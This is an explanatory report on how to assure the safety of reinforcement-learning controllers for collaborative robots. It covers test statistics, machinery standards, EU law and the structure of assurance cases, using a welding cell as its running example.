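After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of episodes end in a failure. Similarly, T hours of continuous operation without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/T failures per hour.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the tester needs nearly 60% more episodes to support the same claim. If the developers retrain the policy because of the failure, the tester has to start counting episodes from zero again, since the earlier ones tested a different policy.

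The rule also assumes that the test episodes come from the same mix of situations as the episodes the claim is about. Runs from a guided search do not meet this assumption, because the algorithm selects them for being dangerous. Ordinary simulated runs support claims only about simulated people, unless the human movement model is representative of real people.

### Three million clean hours

Safety functions, such as the stop that a light barrier triggers, have to meet a performance level. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five levels, from a to e, based partly on how often the function is likely to fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for instance when a stuck relay prevents the light barrier from stopping the arm. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made level d the default for robots. Level d requires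 an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

Showing this by testing alone would require 3/T to be no more than one in a million, so T must be at least 3 million hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the components, the structure of the circuit and its ability to detect its own faults.

A thousand simulators running at five times real speed, about as fast as Thumm and Althoff's, would produce 5,000 hours of operation every hour and reach 3 million hours in 25 days. The human movement model is a harder problem than computing time, because extra hours do not add any movements that the simulator lacks.

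### Contacts and failures of a safety function

The simulator in the earlier example lacked some human movements, and those movements alone led to one contact in 10,000 real episodes. At 60 episodes an hour, that is one contact every 167 hours, or 0.006 per hour. This is 6,000 times the limit of one event per million hours, but the two rates are for different kinds of events.

A relay sticking at night, when nobody is near the robot, can be a dangerous failure without a contact. An operator can also trip and fall towards the arm faster than the speed assumed in the design of its safety layer, which may cause a contact even though every component works as designed. With power and force limiting, some contacts are acceptable.

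The causes of failure also differ. The hourly limit deals mainly with hardware that fails at random, which Huck and colleagues distinguish from systematic errors such as software bugs and design flaws. If a policy responds wrongly to an operator who bends down, it will tend to do so whenever she bends down in the same way. How often this leads to contact depends on her habits and the work, so the rate can change when a new operator starts.

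The comparison does make sense if the learned policy alone keeps the arm away from the operator. The policy then serves as a safety function, and a harmful contact is a failure of that function. A rate of 0.006 contacts per hour would be far too high unless nearly all the contacts were harmless. If a separate safety function can stop the arm, a mistake by the policy leads to harm only when that function also fails or does not cover the situation.

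Rates near the limit appear in research on human movement. Thumm, Frei and colleagues calculated an upper bound of just under one dangerous failure per million hours for their main prediction method. This bound covers only failures to predict where a person will be, so faults in the cameras, the computer or the brakes would add to it.

### A safety integrity level from counted violations

Abbas and colleagues gave their learned grasping policies a safety integrity level (SIL), a rating from 1 to 4 defined in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function fails when needed. SIL 2 requires a PFD between 0.001 and 0.01. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the level depends on the rate of dangerous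 failures, and the upper limit for SIL 2 is one per million hours.

Abbas and colleagues used the scale for rare demands. Their formula is

PFD ≈ (1 − Σπ(s)) × (1 − MTTF),

where Σπ(s) is the share of time that the system spends in safe states, and MTTF is the mean time to a dangerous failure. They calculated the MTTF by dividing the total number of control steps by the number of collisions and speed violations. The risk reduction factor is 1/PFD.

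| | Simulation, conventional | Simulation, safety-driven | Real arm, conventional | Real arm, safety-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTF (steps) | 593.53 | 549.85 | 440.30 | 742.34 |
| PFD | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0023 | 0.0013 |
| Risk reduction factor | 593.53 | 549.85 | 440.30 | 742.34 |

The printed PFDs are 1/MTTF, which is why the risk reduction factors are identical to the MTTFs. The formula cannot produce these PFDs because it subtracts a number of steps from 1, which has no meaning. The researchers set π to zero, so the first bracket equals 1, and the result for the safety-driven policy on the real arm would be an impossible negative probability of 1 − 742.34, or about −741.

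Dividing 1 by the MTTF gives violations per control step, which is not a probability of failure on demand. To estimate that probability, the researchers would have had to count how often the robot needed to avoid something and how often it failed. If it needed to do so in one step out of ten, the safety-driven policy's figure on the real arm would rise from 0.0013 to 0.013, which is too high for SIL 2. The result also depends on the length of a step. If the controller ran twice as fast and the arm moved exactly as before, there would be twice as many steps between violations, and the figure would drop to about 0.0007, which would meet SIL 3.

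The inputs raise further doubts. Abbas and colleagues set π to zero because, they say, the failures in their setting are not hazardous. But in their formula, zero means that the system is never in a safe state, and non-hazardous failures should not count towards a mean time to dangerous failure. Their simulated figures come from 500 episodes in which they raised the work surface by 7.5 centimetres and enlarged the object to provoke failures, so the failure count depends on how difficult they made the test.

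The MTTF figures for the real arm are hard to reconcile with the violations the paper reports. The paper's averages imply about 76 collisions and speed violations for the safety-driven policy and 27 for the conventional one. The safety-driven policy could have the longer MTTF reported only if its tests contained almost five times as many steps as the conventional policy's.

The scale for rare demands is also wrong for a cobot, which may have to avoid people many times in a shift. Even if each control step lasted a full second, 742 steps between violations would be about 12 minutes, or nearly five violations an hour. SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Many of the violations may have been harmless, but the paper does not report how many were dangerous.

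Abbas and colleagues report that an industrial safety expert made the final decision on the SIL, using a risk assessment as well as the PFD. Both policies received SIL 2, including the conventional one, which had no safety terms in its reward and went longer between violations in simulation. The violation counts do not support that level for either policy, because they only measure how often the policies broke certain rules in a particular set of tests, none of which included a person.

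## What machinery standards and law ask of a learned controller

A safety rating like the one Abbas and colleagues gave their policies matters because machinery law holds someone responsible for the finished machine. In the European Union, the law sets general safety requirements, and standards such as ISO 10218 supply the technical detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but if the EU has officially listed it, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements it covers. A manufacturer who chooses another solution has to show in the technical file that it is safe.

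### What ISO 10218 requires

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the complete application, which includes the gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. Since only an application can count as collaborative, the builder of the welding cell cannot rely on the arm maker's description of the arm and must assess the cell.

Part 2 has absorbed most of the rules in ISO/TS 15066, and The Robot Report notes that Part 1 now contains the ones on robot design. Part 2 requires a risk assessment of possible contacts between moving parts and operators. It also has rules for hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and the transitions into and out of collaborative work. Binding annexes cover the separation distance and the performance requirements for safety functions, but the contact limits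 are in an informative annex.

The choice of edition of ISO 13855, the standard on human approach speeds, affects the separation distance. Part 2 refers to the 2010 edition, and for dated references only the cited edition applies. A designer who uses the 2024 edition is therefore using a newer document than the robot standard calls for.

Part 2 grew from 72 to 223 pages in the revision, according to Rocking Robots, but AI and machine learning appear in neither its headings nor the foreword's list of main changes. Its scope excludes medical robots, service robots and places open to the public, among other uses, but not learned controllers. A learned policy in an industrial cell therefore comes under the same general rules as any other program. These rules work well when a conventional safety function stops the arm, because the performance required of that function does not depend on how the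 arm chooses its path. They are harder to apply when the policy itself is the safety function, because the policy's mistakes are not random hardware failures.

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TR 5469, which discusses AI inside a safety function separately from conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

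### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the legislative timeline of AREA (2026), a European trade association. The annex that links ISO 10218-2:2025 to EU law still refers to the Directive, so it does not show which of the Regulation's new requirements the standard covers.

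For most machines, the manufacturer assesses conformity itself. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine. A machine does not need recertifying merely because it contains a separately sold component that a third party has already assessed.

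The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised. The manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

- The notified body examines a representative machine, and the manufacturer ensures that later ones match it.
- The notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system.
- The notified body examines each individual machine, which suits a one-off cell.

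Manufacturers of self-evolving safety functions cannot avoid this step by following a listed standard, as manufacturers of some other high-risk machines can. The Regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, justify the stricter treatment by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

Other requirements govern how the machine behaves, whether or not the learned part performs a safety function. Errors in the control logic and reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazardous situation. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow it to be corrected at all times. Where relevant, such a machine must respond appropriately to people and communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to operators.

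Manufacturers must consider the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. A recital limits this responsibility to conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That surely includes bending down for a dropped part, so simulated tests leave part of this duty unaddressed if the human movement model omits such movements.

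### Does a frozen policy count as self-evolving?

Most of the policies described so far stop learning before anyone works beside the robot. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule on third-party assessment applies to these policies.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours excluding frozen policies, because the network's weights no longer change after training and so its behaviour does not evolve. A recital also exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", and the technical requirements refer to a machine's "learning phase", which suggests that the learning takes place in the machine.

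Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, disagrees. It argues that the evolution happened during training and shows in operation, so most machine-learning components will probably fall under the stricter rules. Intertek has a commercial interest in more outside assessment, but the text partly supports its view. The exemption also requires that the software be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which poorly describes a policy whose responses nobody wrote. A frozen network is still opaque and dependent on its training data, and these are two of the reasons given for the rule. If the rule covered only systems that continue learning, it would cover very few, because hardly anyone would let a safety function change itself during use.

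Although the narrow reading is closer to the wording "self-evolving", the broad reading better fits the purpose of the rule. Until an authority decides which reading applies, a cautious manufacturer would plan for assessment by a notified body.

Official guidance has not yet settled the question. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, which will not be legally binding even when finished. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that, as of 11 November 2026, the Commission's expert group had endorsed four partial chapters, on cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration, and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions, although the experts had decided in April to make AI one of the guide's two main topics.

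### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. A safety component of a machine can be such a system, so a manufacturer might have had to satisfy both the AI Act and machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

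The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few provisions of the Act now apply directly to machinery, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendments. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says that in principle the manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the Act.

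The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, quality management and serious incidents. The AI Act requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the Commission carries this requirement over unchanged, manufacturers who train in simulation may have to show that their simulated people are representative.

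| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus comes into force and moves machinery to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including third-party assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new requirements for high-risk AI apply under the Machinery Regulation |

The Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months (*Digital Omnibus on AI*), and the date for the new machinery requirements matches that delay. A notified body may therefore have to assess a learned safety function during the roughly year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply. Until the EU lists standards for these requirements under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on standards listed under the AI Act.

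### The United Kingdom and the United States

The original welding cell is in a British factory, so the Machinery Regulation applies only if somebody puts such a cell on the market or into service in the EU. The British edition of the robot standard, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is identical to the ISO text and replaces the 2011 edition. In Great Britain, the government decides whether to designate a standard as a way of showing conformity with domestic law. In Northern Ireland, UK law continues to implement the relevant EU law, subject to periodic confirmation. BSI says that following a British Standard does not give immunity from legal obligations.

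The American standard R15.06 is based on the same ISO texts. Rocking Robots reports that the standard's 2012 edition combined both parts of ISO 10218 and that a revised edition has now followed the 2025 changes. R15.06 is a national standard, not a federal law, and does not create an American equivalent of the EU's third-party rule.

### Two designs of the welding cell

Suppose a company in the EU builds the welding cell for its own use after January 2027. Under the Machinery Regulation, the company still counts as the manufacturer. A copy built only for temporary research in a laboratory would be exempt. The company has trained a policy in simulation and frozen it, and can protect the operator in one of two ways.

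In the separate-stop design, the policy only chooses the arm's movements. A laser scanner and a conventional safety controller stop the arm before the operator can reach it, whatever the policy does. In the learned-protection design, the policy receives the operator's position from the sensors and must slow the arm, stop it or move it away in time, because no other function prevents contact.

| | Separate stop | Learned protection |
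|---|---|---|
| What has to meet the performance requirement for safety functions | Scanner, safety controller and brakes | Sensors, policy, computer and brakes |
| Who assesses conformity | The company, unless another part of the cell needs a third party | A notified body, if a frozen policy counts as self-evolving |
| Safety software whose versions the company must log for five years | The stop function | The policy |
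| Safety decisions it must record and keep for a year, if the policy counts as self-evolving | Those of the stop function | Those of the policy |
| High-risk AI requirements due by August 2028 | Probably none for the policy | Probably all, if a third party must assess the policy |

The last row depends on the frozen-policy question because the AI Act, in its original 2024 wording, classified AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needed third-party assessment. If a frozen policy does not count as self-evolving, the learned-protection design could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the high-risk requirements. The company would then self-certify that a neural network adequately protects its workers. It would still have to meet the general safety requirements, but with less outside scrutiny.

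#### What the company has to demonstrate

With a separate stop, most of the safety evidence concerns measurable quantities, including the stopping time, the scanner's coverage, the controller's reliability and the operator's assumed approach speed. The company must still consider hazards that remain after the arm stops, but it does not have to show that the policy responds correctly to every movement the operator might make.

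When a learned policy provides the protection, the company needs evidence of how the policy responds to foreseeable movements and errors. The recording duty is also larger, because the policy makes twenty decisions a second, or 576,000 in an eight-hour shift, and the company would need enough data to reconstruct the ones that affected safety.

#### Retraining the policy

If the company later retrains the policy to work faster, it can keep the existing stop function in the separate-stop design, provided the arm's new speeds, loads and stopping distances stay within the values that function was designed for. In the learned-protection design, every retrained policy is a new version of the safety function and needs new test evidence.

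If another firm buys the cell and retrains the policy in a way the original manufacturer did not plan, the law may treat this as a "substantial modification". The firm would then take on the manufacturer's legal duties and have to arrange a new conformity assessment. To qualify, the change must create a hazard or increase a risk, and it must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to preserve stability or mechanical strength. This definition fits learned protection badly. If a retrained policy reacts too late to a hand, the remedy might be more training rather than a new guard, and it is unclear whether the change would then meet the definition.

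Letting the policy learn during production would be harder to justify. The Regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules, including those the machine makes itself during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. In the separate-stop design, the company can let the policy change and keep the stop function fixed, but in the learned-protection design it would have to show in advance that nothing the policy might learn could endanger the operator.

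#### When a separate stop is no longer separate

A company can turn the separate-stop design into learned protection without meaning to. Suppose its engineers calculate the separation distance for an arm moving at half a metre per second, because the policy has learned to slow the arm to that speed near people. If the arm then moves faster, the stop may come too late, so the operator's safety depends partly on the policy. Because the Regulation defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to carry out a measure that eliminates or reduces a risk, there is a strong case for treating the policy as part of the safety function. The engineers can avoid this dependence by adding a conventional speed monitor that enforces the limit, or by calculating the distance for the arm's full speed.

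Learned perception raises the same problem. If a neural network locates the operator in camera images and passes her position to a conventional controller, the stop works only when the network detects her, so machine learning is still part of the function that protects her.

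## Building the assurance case

The company that builds the welding cell needs an assurance case for either design. If a learned policy protects the operator, the case has to show why training produced a policy that people can safely work beside. Conventional functional safety standards give little guidance on that. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) propose AMLAS-RL, which they adapted from AMLAS, a method for assuring systems that learn from labelled examples.

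Developers work through six stages. In each, they fill in a ready-made argument pattern with the evidence they have gathered, and the completed argument becomes part of the assurance case. If the policy fails a requirement, they return to an earlier stage.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Safety requirements for the learned component |
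| Safety requirements | Requirements from scoping | Requirements that engineers can build and test against |
| Data management | Testable requirements | Data requirements and reasons for them; plans for training, internal tests and verification |
| Model learning | Testable requirements, training plan, internal test plan | Trained policy, development log, internal test results |
| Model verification | Testable requirements, verification plan, policy | Verification results and log |
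| Deployment | System requirements and descriptions, policy, realistic operating scenarios | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour |

Developers who follow the method assume that the requirements from scoping are correct. The evidence for them belongs elsewhere in the assurance case.

These requirements are harder to make testable for reinforcement learning than for an image classifier. An engineer can specify how many false alarms a classifier may raise, because each answer is right or wrong by itself. But whether a single movement of the welding arm is safe often depends on the movements that follow, so the requirements have to describe whole runs. Developers also mark the requirements that conflict with the task, because the reward will have to balance them against it.

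The developers use the plans for training and internal tests. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they are building the policy. Developers typically test, adjust and retrain many times, so if they knew the final tests, they could, even unintentionally, produce a policy that passes those tests and fails others. The verification team also concentrates on finding when the policy fails. For the welding cell, it could build its own simulated people, which might reveal that the policy had adapted to the developers' version.

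### What the simulator has to provide

In AMLAS, developers check their training data for relevance, accuracy, completeness and balance. A reinforcement learner has no fixed dataset, because its own actions help determine which states it encounters. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the four properties to whatever generates those states, usually a simulator.

Relevance means the simulated observations match those the real system will receive. If the real camera loses sight of a hand behind the arm, the simulated camera has to lose it too. Accuracy means the simulated world behaves like the real one, so the simulated arm has to brake as slowly as the real arm does with a full load, and simulated operators have to move as real ones do. Completeness means the simulator covers the whole operating environment, including dropped parts and visitors if these occur in the cell. Balance means training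 visits the important states often enough, which depends on the training plan as well as the simulator.

Balance can conflict with realism. Suppose operators drop a part and bend down for it once in 200 cycles. A training run of 6,000 episodes, the length of Thumm and Althoff's, would then contain only about 30 examples. If developers raise the share to one episode in ten, the learner gets 600, but the contact rate in this mix no longer estimates the real one. If the trained policy touches the operator in 2% of episodes with a dropped part and 0.01% of the others, the two rates are

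training mix: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01% ≈ 0.21%

real mix: 0.005 × 2% + 0.995 × 0.01% ≈ 0.02%

The training mix overstates the contact rate tenfold. Testers can correct for this only if they know how often real operators drop parts.

### A delivery vehicle as a trial run

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. The vehicle has to reach its goal past an obstacle and eight zones that may damage its load, and its energy lasts 250 time steps. The scoping stage produced three safety requirements:

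- SR1: The vehicle reaches its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
- SR2: It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: It hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

Collisions endanger people only indirectly, because somebody has to retrieve the damaged vehicle.

The vehicle earned reward for getting closer to the goal. It lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Under the training plan, the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle had random positions. After training, the developers ran 1,000 tests. The verification team ran 500 tests with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. That team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the journey for a model checker.

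| | Requirement | Internal tests | Verification, random start | Verification, near obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed SR1 and SR2 near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data management stage to reconsider all three plans. Random placement probably seldom started the vehicle this close to the obstacle, so the developers could add more such starts to the training plan.

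A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 tests is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%, so the internal tests do not establish that the vehicle meets SR1. The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain, because 57.6% of 250 tests is compatible with rates from about 51% to 64%. SR2 sets a limit for each mission, but the researchers report only an average. If three missions in four spent 5 steps in the zones and the fourth spent 48, the average would be 15.75, yet a quarter of missions would break the limit.

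The formulas printed for the model checker also swap two labels. As written, they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version. In a real assurance case, a reviewer would need to catch such an error, because a model checker does not check whether a formula expresses the intended requirement.

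Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator represents the vehicle and its environment perfectly, so their example does not test the simulator's accuracy or completeness. It also does not test the move to a physical robot, which they plan as future work, and it includes no people. The example shows how the stages fit together, but it provides no evidence that developers can meet the four demands when the simulator has to include a person.

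### Claims for the welding cell

Suppose the company applies the six stages to the learned-protection design, in which only the policy keeps the arm from hitting the operator. Its assurance case could have this structure:

- The learned policy keeps the arm from injuring the operator in this cell.
  - The company knows what the policy has to do.
    - Hazards: The list of hazards is complete.
    - Requirements: A policy that meets the requirements controls those hazards.
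  - The policy does it in simulation.
    - Reward: The reward matches the requirements.
    - Tests: The tests cover the situations that occur in this cell.
  - The simulated results apply to the real cell.
    - Human movement: The human movement model is sound for this site.
    - Transfer: The policy behaves on the real arm as it did in simulation.
  - The case stays valid in use.
    - Monitoring: Monitoring detects departures from what the case assumes.

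The last column of the table shows what happens to each claim if the human movement model is unsound.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | If the human movement model is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Hazard analysis, accident records, observation of real shifts | Analysts may overlook the operator's own movements, as they did in SASSI | Stands, but simulated tests are a weaker check on it |
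| Requirements | Injury data, contact limits, independent review | A limit on the average contact rate can hide a high risk to one operator | Stands, unless a requirement assumes how people move |
| Reward | Development log, comparison of several rewards, search for reward hacking | A contact penalty that works with simulated people may be too low for real ones | Fails in part |
| Tests | Situation coverage, guided searches, targeted tests by a separate team | Coverage includes only situations that somebody thought to list | Fails |
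| Human movement | Recordings from this site, checks against people whose movements did not go into the model | Recordings made before the policy existed cannot show how people react to it | Fails |
| Transfer | Measurements of braking, delays and sensor errors; trials with a dummy | A dummy does not react like a person | Stands for the arm, fails for its interaction with people |
| Monitoring | Log of movements outside the model, trials with staged movements | Sensors may miss a movement or detect it too late | Stands, and may reveal the problem |

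If the simulated operator never bends down for a dropped part, the omission affects several claims in the assurance case. The hazard analysis may list this movement, and the requirements may state that the arm must stop when someone's head is below the bench. But neither the policy's training nor its tests include a head there. Brake measurements show how fast the arm can stop, but they don't show whether the policy will stop it.

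The argument holds only if all seven claims are true. If an assessor is 95% sure of each one and her doubts are unrelated, she can be only about 70% sure of all seven. If she is 60% sure that the human movement model is sound, she can be at most 60% sure of the whole argument, however good the other evidence is. The company should therefore put most of its effort into the claim with the weakest evidence, which for this design is likely to be the one about human movement.

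### The same case with a safety shield

Now suppose the company uses a verified shield, which stops the arm before a person could reach it whatever the policy does.

| Claim | With learned protection | With a verified shield |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Needed | Needed, including what an arm at rest can do |
| Requirements | Needed | Needed |
| Reward matches requirements | Needed | Unnecessary for preventing contact |
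| Human movement model is sound | Needed for how people behave and how often | Needed only for how fast and how far people can move |
| Tests cover the site's situations | Needed for the policy's responses | Unnecessary for the policy; testers check the shield instead |
| Policy's behaviour transfers | Needed | Unnecessary for preventing contact |
| Monitoring | Needed | Needed, mainly for human speed, sensor errors and stopping times |
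| Sensors locate every body part within a known error | Part of the transfer claim | New as a separate claim |
| Arm always stops within the assumed distance | Part of the transfer claim | New as a separate claim |
| Software matches the proof, and every command passes through it | Does not arise | New |

The new claims take work to establish, but engineers can support most of them with measurements and code reviews. The claim about human movement also becomes much easier to check, because the company has to justify a few limits on speed and reach rather than show that a simulator reproduces a working day. Thumm and colleagues, in their work on reducing interventions, say that they can guarantee safety both in simulation and on a real robot by calculating with sets of possible movements. The guarantee holds as long as the real people, sensors and brakes stay within the limits used to calculate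 those sets. If the simulated people used for training were unrealistic, the shielded arm would probably stop more often, but the proof would still hold.

In simulated navigation tasks similar to the delivery vehicle's, Thumm and colleagues report no safety violations with their shield, which was given exact obstacle positions. The unshielded vehicle hit the obstacle in 5% to 8% of missions. Imrie and colleagues also suggest that developers who find failures during deployment might add a layer that overrides the policy's actions.

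A shield against contact does not correct all of the policy's mistakes. If the arm lets go of a heavy workpiece too early, the part can fall on the operator's foot even if the arm never comes near her. The company needs either another conventional safeguard for that hazard or the full set of claims about learning.

### Relying on learned avoidance as well

A policy that has learned to keep clear of people triggers the shield less often. If the shield stops the arm four times in a 30-second cycle, and each stop takes 1.5 seconds including the restart, the stops take up a fifth of the cycle. A policy that avoids most of them saves several seconds per cycle. It may also limit the harm when somebody moves faster than the speed assumed in the shield's design.

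The company can have both benefits without relying on the policy in its safety argument. If the policy has learned badly, the shield intervenes more often and the work takes longer. Thumm and colleagues' proactive replacement and projection also reduce stops, without requiring learned avoidance.

A company may want to rely on the policy to claim a lower accident rate or shorten the separation distance. It can multiply the policy's failure rate by the shield's only if the two failures are independent. Suppose somebody close to the arm moves faster than the shield's speed limit in one cycle out of 100,000, and the policy alone touches simulated people in one cycle out of 1,000. If the failures were independent, there would be one contact in 100 million cycles. But a lunge that breaks the speed limit is also a movement that was rare or absent in the policy's training. If the policy fails to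 avoid half of these lunges, the rate is one contact in 200,000 cycles, 500 times higher.

Training with the shield switched on can make this problem worse, because the shield keeps the arm out of the situations in which the policy would be the last defence. To rely on the policy, the company would have to test how it responds when the shield's assumptions fail. That requires a model of human movement that includes lunges and falls at realistic rates, and evidence that the policy's response transfers to the real arm. The company would then need most of the claims that the shield had made unnecessary, so the safety argument is stronger if it does not depend on what the policy has learned.

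### A case that changes during operation

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) argues that a learning system needs an assurance case that changes as the system does. In a conventional case, engineers predict how the system might fail and show that they have prevented those failures. The case is valid only while the predictions hold. A system that keeps learning may behave differently later, and nobody can foresee every way it might fail. Bragg and Habli therefore want the case to show that the system can also deal safely with situations its designers did not predict.

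They divide the argument into four claims:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can change its configuration without creating new hazards.
- If it cannot do that, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

In the welding cell, the configuration could be the current policy and its speed settings, and the fail-safe state could be an arm at rest with the welder off. The transition between them should have its own claim because an arm that brakes hard might throw a heavy workpiece from its gripper.

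Someone or something also has to detect when the system should enter the fail-safe state. Accident counts are lagging indicators, which reveal a problem only after harm has occurred. Bragg and Habli call for leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. For the welding cell, these could include a rising number of emergency stops per shift, or hands passing closer to the moving arm than they did a month ago.

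They also raise the possibility of a learning system updating its own safety case, which they call "highly contentious". This would be a poor choice for a cobot, because a system that misjudges how people move could also misjudge the evidence of its mistakes.

Bragg and Habli offer an outline but do not develop the evidence for the four claims. They also have in mind systems that learn during use. The company's policy is frozen, but the people in the cell keep learning, so the predictions in the case can still go out of date.

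#### The semantic gap

A case may also need changing because the specification was incomplete from the start. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification its builders work from. For example, the company wants the arm to stay out of the operator's way, and its specification might require a distance of at least 30 centimetres. An arm that stays 31 centimetres from her face all day would meet the specification but still be in her way.

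Burton and colleagues identify three causes of the gap. The system's surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and unpredictable, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. Someone handing a colleague a hot part waits until the colleague is looking, but may never think to write this down as a rule.

With reinforcement learning, a policy can learn behaviour that engineers could not specify step by step. Burton and colleagues argue that this moves the difficulty from specifying the right behaviour to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. For a cobot trained in simulation, much of that demonstration depends on the human movement model.

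One of their examples is AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses only recorded data, and some fluid losses do not appear in the records. It may therefore recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A cobot has a similar problem if its sensors detect where the operator's hands are but not whether she is paying attention.

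Developers usually narrow the gap by restricting what the system does. Some self-driving cars operate only in carefully mapped areas, and their developers may relax the limits as evidence accumulates. The welding cell could start with one trained operator, one type of workpiece and a low top speed. These restrictions make the claims easier to support, but they reduce the benefit of using a learned policy.

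Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment to help engineers check whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. They expect some uncertainty to remain because both the system and its environment are complex, and they consider it essential to keep reviewing the strength of the safety claims. They also expect engineers to amend specifications after deployment, and propose using operational data to check whether the original safety case was accurate.

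### What should reopen the case

Before the cell starts work, the company should decide which events will reopen the assurance case, because once production depends on the cell, managers have a reason to treat every change as minor.

| Event | What to re-examine with learned protection | What to re-examine with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reward, tests, transfer and human movement | Whether speeds, loads and stopping distances stay within the shield's limits |
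| New task | All seven claims | Hazards, requirements, human reach, sensor coverage and stopping times |
| New staff | Human movement and tests | Whether the limits on speed and reach fit them, and whether the sensors detect them reliably |
| Movement outside the model | Human movement first, then reward, tests and transfer | Human speed limit, sensor errors and separation distance |

Retraining affects the claim about human movement because a new policy may exploit different flaws in the model, and people may react differently to the way the arm now moves.

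If the company plans for new staff, it does not have to reopen the assurance case each time it hires someone. Kirschner and colleagues found that people startle more at a robot's first approach, so the company could include beginners in its recordings or run the arm more slowly during each person's first shifts. It would still have to review the case if it hired someone outside the range it had planned for, such as a much taller person or a wheelchair user.

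The number of movements outside the model that should reopen the case depends on the rate the company assumed. Suppose it assumed that the model fails to cover one cycle in 1,000. It should then expect about five such cycles in ten shifts of 500 cycles. If the assumed rate is correct and the cycles are independent, eleven or more would occur in only about 1.4% of ten-shift periods, so eleven is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate were three times as high, the count would reach eleven in about 88% of ten-shift periods. The company should investigate even a single dangerous movement straight away.

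The proof for a shield assumes that people move only within the predicted set, so a single confirmed movement outside that set contradicts it. Hands sometimes exceed 2 metres per second in ordinary activities, so an assurance case that treats such speeds as impossible may be wrong from the first shift. The company should instead state how often it expects people to exceed this speed and how much harm could result, and reopen the case if the log shows that either estimate was too low.

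Production may not have to stop while the company reviews the case. The company could put up a temporary fence, or use conventional controls to limit the arm to a speed at which contact stays below the force limits.
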